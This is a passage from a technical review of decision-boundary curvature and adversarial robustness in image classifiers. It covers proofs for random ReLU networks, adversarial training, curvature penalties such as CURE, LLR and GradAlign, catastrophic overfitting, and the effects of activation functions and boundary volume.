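*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a single output whose sign gives the label. Each layer must be much narrower than the one before, with the ratio of their widths tending to zero as the networks grow. For almost all such networks, following the gradient from an input x with d values reverses the label within a distance of about |x|/√d, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a photograph, d is the number of colour values and |x|/√d is their root mean square, which is about 0.5 for a typical CIFAR-10 image on a scale from 0 to 1.

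The proof shows that the gradient stays above a minimum length throughout a ball around the input, and that the output starts close enough to zero for a short path to reach zero. The proof doesn't limit how much the gradient changes direction along that path, so it doesn't establish that the network is nearly linear or that its boundary is nearly flat.

Bubeck and others (2021) removed the condition on shrinking widths for networks with two layers. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest (it is enough if each width is at most a fixed power of every other). They prove that the gradient hardly changes over the distance to the adversarial example, which does limit the boundary's shape. If the gradient throughout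 a ball around the image differs from the gradient at the image by at most a tenth of the latter's length, then the boundary's normal anywhere in the ball is within about 5.7 degrees of the gradient at the image.

The narrowest layer before a given point in the network determines how well the proof controls the gradient there, because that layer limits the number of dimensions in which nearby inputs can differ. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, some random networks compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open what happens at depths between fixed and very large, and in networks of exponential width. Melamed and colleagues list Montanari and Wu (2022) among those who extended these results to a larger family of random networks.

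The theorems describe networks far wider than real ones. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, multiplied by a factor that depends on the chance of failure, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and a largest width of 3,072, the minimum would be more than 10²¹⁷ units. The theorem doesn't guarantee near-linearity in much smaller networks, though it may well appear in them.

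The guarantee also doesn't cover the distances that matter for random noise. On the scale used in the proof, an input with d pixels has length √d, and its distance to the boundary is at most a constant. When that distance is close to the constant, noise must have a length of about √d to cross a flat boundary, which makes it about as long as the input. The ball in which the gradient is nearly constant is much smaller. So a random network's boundary can be provably flat at the distances an attacker needs, while its shape at the distances noise needs remains an open question. Poole and colleagues found that curvature in random networks can grow with depth.

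### From random networks to trained ones

The main assumption of these proofs is that the weights are independent, which is no longer true after training. Training adjusts the weights in all layers together to raise the correct class's score, and it can concentrate the network's sensitivity in a few directions. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour they had with random weights.

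In a small test on MNIST, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to separate even digits from odd ones. They rescaled every image to a length of 28, so that |x|/√d = 1, and found adversarial examples within a distance of a few units for most of 1,000 images. The distances have the order of magnitude the theorem predicts, but a short distance doesn't show whether the network was nearly linear between an image and its adversarial example.

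The proof by Melamed and colleagues for two-layer networks, described in the previous section, does cover training, but only for directions in which the data don't vary. It limits the change in the gradient to an amount proportional to the length of the step. In wide networks, this limit also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of such directions. The limit is therefore small only for steps much shorter than that square root, which again excludes noise as long as the input.

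The distance to the boundary within a subspace depends strongly on the choice of subspace. For CIFAR-10 images, the √(d/m) law predicts that the shortest change that crosses the boundary in a random 50-dimensional subspace is 7.8 times the margin. Paiton and colleagues (2026) instead built subspaces from adversarial directions for networks trained on these images, and found that the distance grew only slowly with dimension. The changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction for the naturally trained network, and beyond about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

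Comparing each of their mean curvatures with 2/(rd), where r is that image's own margin, could also settle whether these boundaries are flat for random noise. Adversarial training lowers the curvature, but it also lowers this threshold by widening the margin. When the margin grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.0065 to 0.0013. At the larger margin, random noise needs a length of 27.7 to cross a flat boundary, which is about the length of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph as a vector of pixel values.

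## How training flattens or bends the boundary

Adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter near images, but flatness seems to explain only a small part of the resulting robustness. Other methods can make a network about equally flat, but it is still easy to fool unless its loss also rises less steeply around each image. Adversarial training can also fail and make the boundary more curved, leaving a network whose gradient turns by almost 90 degrees within the range of perturbations it was trained to resist.

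### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the loss ℓ, averaged over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each image:

min over weights of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ].

Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, as Qin, Martens and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), so training approximates it with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the limit if it has gone outside.

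A quadratic approximation of the loss shows why this should reduce curvature. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. For changes of Euclidean length up to ε, the worst loss is then at most

ℓ(x) + ε|g| + ε²ν/2.

Training can lower this limit by fitting the image better, shrinking the gradient or reducing the curvature. Curvature matters more for larger perturbations, because its term grows with the square of ε. The formula doesn't determine which of these three changes will lower the limit most.

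### Curvature before and after adversarial training

To isolate the effect of adversarial examples, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them a little longer on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. In slices along the normal and a random direction, the boundary became flatter and moved further from the image. The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, also shrank sharply. Paiton and colleagues later confirmed the flattening by measuring the curvature of the boundary itself.

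The extra training flattened the loss, which made single-step attacks almost as effective as multi-step ones. With changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, the original CIFAR-10 network was 38.0% accurate under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived limits on the distance r to the nearest misclassified point. They assume two classes and a loss that is exactly quadratic around the image. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label, and let u be the direction of greatest curvature. Then

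(|g|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/|g|²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

For |g| = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the limits are:

| Largest curvature of the loss, ν | Lower limit on r | Upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With the gradient and c fixed, more curvature brings the nearest error closer. The two limits are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it.

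The quadratic assumption can be poor for images that the network classifies confidently. If F is exactly linear, with a value of 5 at the image and a gradient of length 50, the true margin is 0.1. But the usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), is almost level at F = 5, so the formula gives a distance of 0.27.

### Penalising curvature directly

A correlation between flatness and robustness doesn't establish which causes which. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the loss proportional to

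|∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)|²,

where z is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. This is the finite-step method described earlier, applied in a direction where the loss tends to curve strongly. The penalty needs two gradient computations, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

They applied it for 20 epochs to normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and tested them with 20-step PGD and changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work:

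| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Natural | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Natural | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |

Penalizing curvature alone gave most of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature is lower. They suggest that the remaining gap in robustness comes from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen settings.

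The stated units for the step h may be wrong. Its length is given as 1.5 with pixel values from 0 to 255, but the attacks on that scale can be up to 443 long. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the attacks would be up to 1.74 long, which is close to the length of h.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin and colleagues measured linearity over the whole region that an attacker can reach. Their measure is the largest error of a prediction based on the gradient at the image:

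γ = max over |δ| ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" tracks γ, the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation near an input, during adversarial training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With one or two steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per training example, γ was around 10, and the final network had zero accuracy under the strongest attack tested. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under that attack was about 46%.

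An attack δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, where γ is the largest error of the linear prediction near x. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on γ and one on |δ·∇ℓ(x)| at the point where that error is largest. LLR still has to search for that point, but it can use fewer steps than adversarial training. On ImageNet, it used two steps instead of 30, and training time fell from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware.

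The ImageNet network kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks with changes of up to 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, both figures were just above 6%. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR reached 51.1%, TRADES (which balances accuracy against robustness) 49.5%, adversarial training 48.8% and CURE 45.4%. All four methods used the same architecture and a smooth activation function. These rankings date from 2019 and don't indicate what current training methods achieve.

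Qin and colleagues also tried the penalty on γ alone. Accuracy under attack was 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% on ImageNet, slightly higher than with adversarial training. The penalty applies to the loss and not to the scores or the boundary, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that linearity causes robustness.

### What changes when the penalty is on the loss

As explained earlier, the loss can become flatter without any change in the boundary's curvature. Consider two classifiers in which F is exactly linear and equals 5 at an image, but one has a gradient five times as long as the other:

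| | Steep classifier | Shallow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient of F | 50 | 10 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Curvature of the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian | 16.6 | 0.66 |
| γ for changes of length up to 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.005 |

Both boundaries are planes, but the loss is far flatter by both measures for the classifier with the wider margin. The wider margin could therefore cause part of the flattening seen after adversarial training, rather than result from it.

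Penalising γ is also close to adversarial training. For an image that the network classifies confidently, the loss and its gradient are nearly zero, so γ is almost equal to the worst loss nearby, which is what adversarial training minimises. In the steep classifier, the worst loss within a distance of 0.1 is 0.69 and γ is 0.65. Qin and colleagues prove that, with the usual loss, the change predicted by the gradient is at most √(2(γ + e)/p), where p is the probability given to the correct class and e is the error of a local quadratic model. A small γ therefore tends to keep the gradient small in the directions an attack can use, so the penalty's success could be due to either linearity or a shallow slope.

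CURE has a similar problem. The boundary's curvature depends on second derivatives along tangent directions, but CURE measures how the gradient changes along the direction given by the signs of its components, which is roughly normal to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got almost identical results when they used the gradient's direction itself. If F were quadratic, with a gradient of (1, 0) at some point and its only nonzero second derivative along the second axis, that version of the penalty would have the same value there however strongly the boundary curved. They also found that an estimate of the size of the whole Hessian fell during training. But the largest eigenvalues dominate that estimate, and the direction of greatest curvature lies close to the gradient, so the estimate could fall without the boundary becoming flatter.

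With two classes, one can use the loss to compute the curvature of the surface of constant F that passes through the image. One removes the normal component of the loss's Hessian, as in the formula for K, and divides by the length of the loss's gradient. This curvature describes the boundary only if neighbouring surfaces have similar shapes.

*Dynamics to decision* gives a case where a flatter loss would be undesirable. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction, the ideal boundary is a plane. The correct class probability is a sigmoid of αr, where r is the signed distance from the plane and α is the distance between the class averages divided by the variance. This probability changes fastest at the boundary, at a rate of α/4. A penalty that reduced this rate would make the probabilities less accurate without making the boundary flatter.

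### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient can fail because the loss is level at the image, even if the boundary is close. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look flat and robust.

A curvature measurement should use several step sizes, up to at least the margin, because short steps can miss a bend farther from the image. Suppose F along some path is 1 − 20·ReLU(s − 0.02), where s is the distance from the image. F is constant for the first 0.02, so any measurement at the image with a shorter step would find no slope and no curvature. Beyond that distance, F falls steeply, reaching zero at the boundary, where s = 0.07.

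Masking can also come from rounding. For example, multiplying all scores by 10 raises an image's F from 5 to 50. In single precision, the computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the usual calculation gives a loss gradient of zero. PGD on the loss can't move the image, even though the scaling hasn't moved the boundary. Attacking F directly avoids this. Qin and colleagues attacked differences between scores because this reduced accuracy more than attacking the usual loss.

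The main test for masking is whether a stronger or different attack finds many more errors. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps against their CURE-trained WideResNet from 20 to 100, its accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. Qin and colleagues measured 37.6% accuracy on a published CURE network, using an attack with 20 random starting points and every class as a target. CURE's robustness is therefore mostly real, even if it is somewhat lower than the original attack suggested.

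Adversarial training may cause some masking too. When Qin and colleagues strengthened their attack on CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for adversarial training and 2.2 points for LLR.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes much less computation with a single FGSM step per example, but it can fail suddenly through the catastrophic overfitting mentioned earlier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to classify the single-step examples correctly, but it misclassified other images within the same distance of the originals.

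They measured the change in shape with "gradient alignment", the average cosine of the angle between the loss's gradient at an image and its gradient at a random point nearby:

average of cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where each component of η is drawn evenly from −ε to ε. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

Gradient alignment reflects boundary geometry more closely than the penalties above, because the length of the gradient doesn't affect it. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is always parallel to the gradient of F, so the alignment shows how far the normal to the surfaces of constant F turns. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, η has a length of about 1.0, and the normal turned by roughly 18 degrees over that distance before the failure and 87 degrees after it. If the curvatures were constant along the way, an 18-degree turn would correspond to a root-mean-square curvature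 of about 0.33.

Training produced the strong non-linearity. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a very wide single-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5. To see how training lowers it, they trained a single-layer network with only four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On a clean image, most of its ReLU units were off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

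An earlier remedy, by Wong and others, starts FGSM from a random point near the image. They thought it worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to the corners of the permitted region, where FGSM examples also lie. Accuracy under attack was 50.6% with the restriction and 50.5% without it, so variety wasn't essential.

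One explanation for why random starts help FGSM training is that they shorten the average change to the image, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With the recommended settings, the average change is about as long as an ordinary FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. A fixed step of 7/255 without a random start gave 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. In both cases, training stopped before any collapse. Random starts failed when the limit on the change was 10/255.

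The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255 and brought single-step training closer to ten-step PGD training, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. At limits of up to 6/255, all the methods compared performed about equally well, so the penalty wasn't needed. On ImageNet, single-step training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

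Linearity helps indirectly in GradAlign. FGSM finds the best possible attack when the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, so GradAlign keeps the training examples difficult, and training on those examples makes the classifier robust. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes linear prediction error for the same purpose, as does the more recent ELLE method described earlier.

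In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images declines gradually over long training, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. Networks trained with GradAlign still showed a slight decline of this kind. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activation functions largely prevent robust overfitting.

### Flatter networks that are barely harder to fool

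The best available test of cause and effect comes from Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They measured the curvature of the loss relative to its slope:

C = |H| / |g|,

where |H| is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, and a small constant added to |g| prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change C, so a network doesn't appear flatter just because its loss has been scaled down.

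For a chain of layers, C is provably at most a sum with one term per layer, each proportional to that layer's curvature times the slopes of the layers before it. To keep this sum small, the low-curvature network (LCNN) uses linear layers that can't enlarge a change in their input, a smooth activation function whose sharpness is penalised, and a penalised limit on how much batch normalisation can stretch its input. The penalty depends only on the network's parameters, so it requires no second derivatives.

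They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with PGD. In the table, "gradient penalty" means a penalty on the length of the loss's gradient. Adversarial training used three-step attacks of length 0.1:

| Training | Average gradient length | Average C | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Attack of length 0.1 (%) | Attack of length 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
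| LCNN | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

The LCNN reduced C by almost three quarters, to about the level of adversarial training. But at an attack length of 0.1, it raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, while adversarial training raised it by 27. The gradient penalty alone raised accuracy by 23.5 points, even though it left C higher than the LCNN did.

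CURE seems to work mainly by making the gradient smaller. CURE and the gradient penalty led to the same average gradient length and almost the same accuracy under attack, although CURE's C was higher. This weakens the conclusion that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew from CURE's success.

Curvature has some effect on accuracy under attack. Adding the LCNN's design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at an attack length of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. The quadratic approximation predicts this larger benefit at the longer distance. Without the gradient penalty, the LCNN gained only 1.6 points at 0.2, so low curvature seems to help more when the slope is already shallow.

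Srinivas and colleagues say that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but their theorem shows only that low curvature and a small slope are together sufficient to keep the loss from changing much. It gives an upper limit on the change that depends on both. The loss of a network with high curvature could still change little if it curved in a harmless direction. The upper limit on r from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues comes closer to proving that low curvature is necessary. It implies that r can't exceed √(2c/ν), so strong upward curvature of the loss rules out a wide margin, at least where the quadratic approximation holds.

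Low curvature also limits gradient masking. If C is at most K throughout a neighbourhood of an image, the gradient at a distance s from the image is at most e^(Ks) times as long as at the image itself. For s = 0.1, this factor is about 12 when K = 25, but more than 500 billion when K = 271. A small gradient at the image is therefore weak evidence of how a standard network behaves a tenth of a unit away.

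C is still not a measure of boundary curvature. With two classes and a linear F, it equals the probability of the correct class times the length of F's gradient, so the steep and shallow classifiers above would have values of about 50 and 10, though both have flat boundaries. This dependence on the gradient also helps explain why the gradient penalty reduced C. With two classes, a low C does guarantee that the surface of constant F through the image is fairly flat, because C is at least as large as any of that surface's principal curvatures there.

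Measurements on training images can also be misleading. Srinivas and colleagues report that the standard network's gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while C differed by only 2.5%.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) continues this work by penalizing an upper limit on the curvature of the whole network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, this limit is a sum of contributions from the layers. This design restricts both slope and curvature, so any gain in robustness could come from either.

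## How depth, activation function and architecture matter

In networks with random weights, the maximum curvature of the decision boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers. It is less clear how much a network's design affects its boundary after training, because few studies vary only the design.

### What to hold constant

A comparison of two networks should use the same pixel scale for both and report the curvature, κ, and the curvature times the margin, κr. Both networks need smooth activation functions, or the same finite step if they use ReLU. The method of choosing boundary points must also be the same, because Paiton and colleagues found higher mean curvature at boundary points close to an image than at those between two test images.

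Training starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so two runs of the same program give different networks. Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, points out that such networks can have equal test accuracy but different decision boundaries, and can disagree about individual images. An effect of architecture is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the variation between runs of a single architecture. Paiton and colleagues compared five runs on MNIST. They give figures for the number and length of the adversarial directions, but describe the curvature as consistent without giving its spread.

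### Exponential growth in random networks

Poole and colleagues studied fully connected tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. They drew each weight at random with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and each bias with variance σ_b². In wide networks like these, the root-mean-square pre-activation settles at a fixed value, √q*, within about four layers.

The fate of a small difference between two inputs then depends on the stretch factor,

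χ₁ = σ_w² × average of [φ′(√q* z)]²,

where φ′ is the slope of tanh and z is a standard normal variable. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of the difference by χ₁. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart and the network is chaotic. At the default settings of their simulations (σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3), q* is about 12.6 and χ₁ about 2.4. A small difference therefore grows about 1.5 times per layer and 74 times over ten layers.

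Stretching a curve makes it straighter, but tanh also bends it. Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through the network and derived the curvature of the curve it forms in layer l:

κ_l² = 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ_(l−1)²/χ₁.

Here χ₂ has the same formula as χ₁, but with the second derivative of tanh instead of its slope, and the curvatures are multiplied by √N. The first term adds new curvature, and the last term is the old curvature, reduced by stretching. At the default settings, the scaled curvature rises from 0.28 to a steady 1.3. The curve keeps this curvature while its length grows exponentially, so its total turning also grows exponentially. Extra width can't replace depth here, because with a single hidden layer of tanh units, the scaled length of the curve can grow no faster than the square root of the number of units.

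The decision boundary is a plane in the network's last layer. In each earlier layer, back to the input, it is the set of points that the network maps onto that plane. Poole and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures numerically at successive layers of one network and found that some of them grew exponentially towards the input.

Stretching increases curvature when a surface is traced from a layer's output back to its input. If a layer doubles every distance, a sphere of radius 1 in its output comes from a sphere of radius 0.5 in its input, so the curvature κ doubles. But the distance r to the boundary halves, so κr stays the same. Exponential growth in κ therefore doesn't necessarily make the boundary less flat over the length of a margin. The bending that each layer adds could still increase κr, but Poole and colleagues don't report margins, so their results don't show whether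 it does.

Their result is compatible with the mostly flat boundaries found near photographs. They plot only the four largest and four smallest of the 999 principal curvatures, so most of the others could be close to zero. They also reached the boundary from random starting points rather than from images.

The default weights are also unusually large. He initialisation, a common recipe for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² to 2. Since a ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, this makes χ₁ exactly 1, on the border between order and chaos. Training moves the weights away from these random values, and Poole and colleagues suggest random networks as a baseline for studying what it changes. A direct test of depth would train networks that differ only in their number of layers and compare κr at the boundary points nearest the same images.

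### The second derivative of the activation function

In a network with one hidden layer, the curvature comes entirely from the activation function σ. Let hᵢ be the pre-activation of unit i, uᵢ its gradient with respect to the image, and aᵢ the weight of the unit's output in F. The boundary's curvature in a tangent direction v is then

κ(v) = −Σ aᵢσ″(hᵢ)(uᵢ·v)² / |∇F|.

ReLU concentrates this bending at its creases, while a smooth activation function spreads it over a range of hᵢ.

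A sharply curved activation function doesn't guarantee a sharply curved boundary, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel, as they can at creases. The size of the weights matters too. SiLU, the smooth function z times the sigmoid of z, has a second derivative of 0.5 at zero. Doubling a SiLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the slope of its contribution to F at hᵢ = 0 unchanged but doubles the second derivative there. The same change doesn't affect a ReLU unit's contribution.

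*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* compares five activation functions in ResNet-18 networks. Two of them are less common: LiSHT is z·tanh(z), and Mish is z·tanh(log(1 + e^z)). Training used ten-step PGD attacks with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and the tests used 20 steps and five restarts. The table adds each function's second derivative at zero to the reported accuracies under attack. "Best" is the accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images:

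| Activation | σ″(0) | CIFAR-10, training images (%) | CIFAR-10, test images (%) | CIFAR-10, best (%) | CIFAR-100, test images (%) | CIFAR-100, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27 | 47.21 | 50.31 | 18.62 | 22.48 |
| ReLU | undefined | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 | 18.81 | 25.91 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 | 21.56 | 26.33 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00 | 49.18 | 49.62 | 24.27 | 25.88 |
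| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 | 24.29 | 25.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, but almost entirely because training accuracy falls. Test accuracy stays between 47% and 49%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's final test accuracy is 5.5 points higher than ReLU's, but stopping the ReLU network at its best checkpoint gives 25.91%, slightly more than SiLU ever reaches. A low-curvature activation function therefore seems to have much the same effect as stopping training early.

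The largest eigenvalue of the network's Hessian was also higher for activation functions with more curvature. This is only indirect evidence about the boundary, because the Hessian was measured at test images rather than on the boundary, and the measurement didn't remove the normal component or divide by the gradient's length. The paper says it doesn't prove a steady relationship between activation curvature and robustness.

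Smoothness doesn't seem essential. The paper reports a similar reduction in overfitting with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero. It uses the difference between the two slopes as an approximate curvature. When the slopes are closer together, the boundary turns less at a crease between facets. For example, if the lower slope is 0.1, switching the unit on changes the gradient of F by 90% as much as with ReLU.

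### The volume of a boundary

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) compares networks by the size of their decision boundaries. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions, so its "volume" is the counterpart of an ordinary surface's area. A boundary with many folds or separate pieces should have a larger volume than a simple one.

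Nobody can measure this volume directly in so many dimensions, but the thin layer of points on either side of the boundary is easier to measure. For a smooth surface of volume A, a formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939 gives the size of the layer within a distance ε as

V(ε) = 2ε(A + ε²k₂/3 + …),

as long as the layer doesn't overlap itself. The term k₂ depends on curvature. When ε is small, the size of the layer is almost exactly proportional to A. For an ordinary sphere of radius 1 and ε = 0.1, the curvature term adds only 0.3%.

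To estimate V, Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points in a chosen region and attacked each one with FGSM. The share of points whose label changed within ε estimates the share of the region that lies in the layer. It is a lower bound, because FGSM can miss a nearby boundary. They used two main regions:

- TrainBvol covers small cubes around training images, in which each colour value changes by at most δ.
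- LAdvBvol covers similar cubes around boundary points between training images of different classes, which they found by bisection.

Because CIFAR-10 images have so many dimensions, most points in a cube around an image are far from it, even when δ is small. A random point in the cube is typically 6.4 from the image when δ = 0.2 and 1.6 when δ = 0.05. Both distances are many times the usual margin of 0.1, so TrainBvol mostly describes parts of the boundary much farther from the image than the boundary's nearest point.

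FGSM limits the largest change to any single value, whereas Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the difference only multiplies every volume by the same constant. They prove that, for a randomly oriented plane, the ratio of the Euclidean distance to the largest single change is nearly constant. Their formula gives a ratio of about 0.80, which can't be right, because the Euclidean length of a change is never less than its largest component. The formula is missing a factor of √d, which would make the ratio √(2d/π), or about 44 for CIFAR-10.

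The corrected ratio is still nearly constant for random planes, so the error doesn't undermine the method. But the boundary normals of trained networks aren't random. If one architecture concentrates its gradient on fewer pixels than another, its ratio is lower and its layer is thinner in Euclidean terms. Two boundaries of equal volume could then give different measurements.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks

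Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, a technique that removes random units at each training step to discourage overfitting. They applied it to the last hidden layer at rates from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In the convolutional networks, TrainBvol was usually lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam training method, for example, TrainBvol was lowest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy was highest at around 0.4. LAdvBvol generally rose with dropout. Because the two volumes often moved in opposite directions, the abstract overstates the result when it describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in these networks.

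Results for the fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, LAdvBvol fell with dropout under one training method and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of LAdvBvol, while on CIFAR-10 three small peaks in accuracy coincided with minima. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks tend to occur at turning points in one of the volumes. Some agreement is likely by chance, because the curves are noisy and either a minimum or a maximum of either volume counts as a match.

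In most of the experiments, networks with higher dropout rates were also trained for longer, so the results may partly reflect training time. The experiments also don't establish which architecture has the smaller boundary, because the values of ε and δ differed between most pairs of networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, δ was 0.2 for the fully connected networks and 0.05 for the convolutional ones.

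### What volume reveals about curvature

A boundary's volume does not determine how curved it is. Ten parallel planes have ten times the volume of one plane but no curvature. Adding a ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.063 to a flat boundary gives it a curvature of 10 at the crests but increases its volume by only 0.25%.

The curvature term in Weyl's formula, k₂, could reveal more, but only about some kinds of bending. To compute it, one multiplies each pair of principal curvatures at each point, adds the products, and sums the result over the surface. If the boundary bends in only one direction, every product is zero, so a cylinder gives the same result as a plane. Positive and negative curvatures can also largely cancel.

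Burfitt and colleagues kept ε small to exclude the effects of curvature, but it may not have been small enough in every experiment. To measure TrainBvol for the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, they used ε = 0.0025, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.11 if the ratio of Euclidean distance to ε is 44. If the boundary had a curvature of 1 in ten directions, the curvature terms would add nearly a fifth to the size of the layer within that distance of the boundary. If five of the ten curvatures were −1 instead, the terms would subtract about 2%.

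On MNIST, TrainBvol at first grew faster than linearly as ε increased. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature, and they found the effect was weaker at higher dropout rates. They suggest that measuring TrainBvol over a range of ε could become a way to estimate curvature. Such an estimate would describe the boundary's average curvature in the sampled region, not its curvature at the point nearest an image.

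### Comparisons across architecture families

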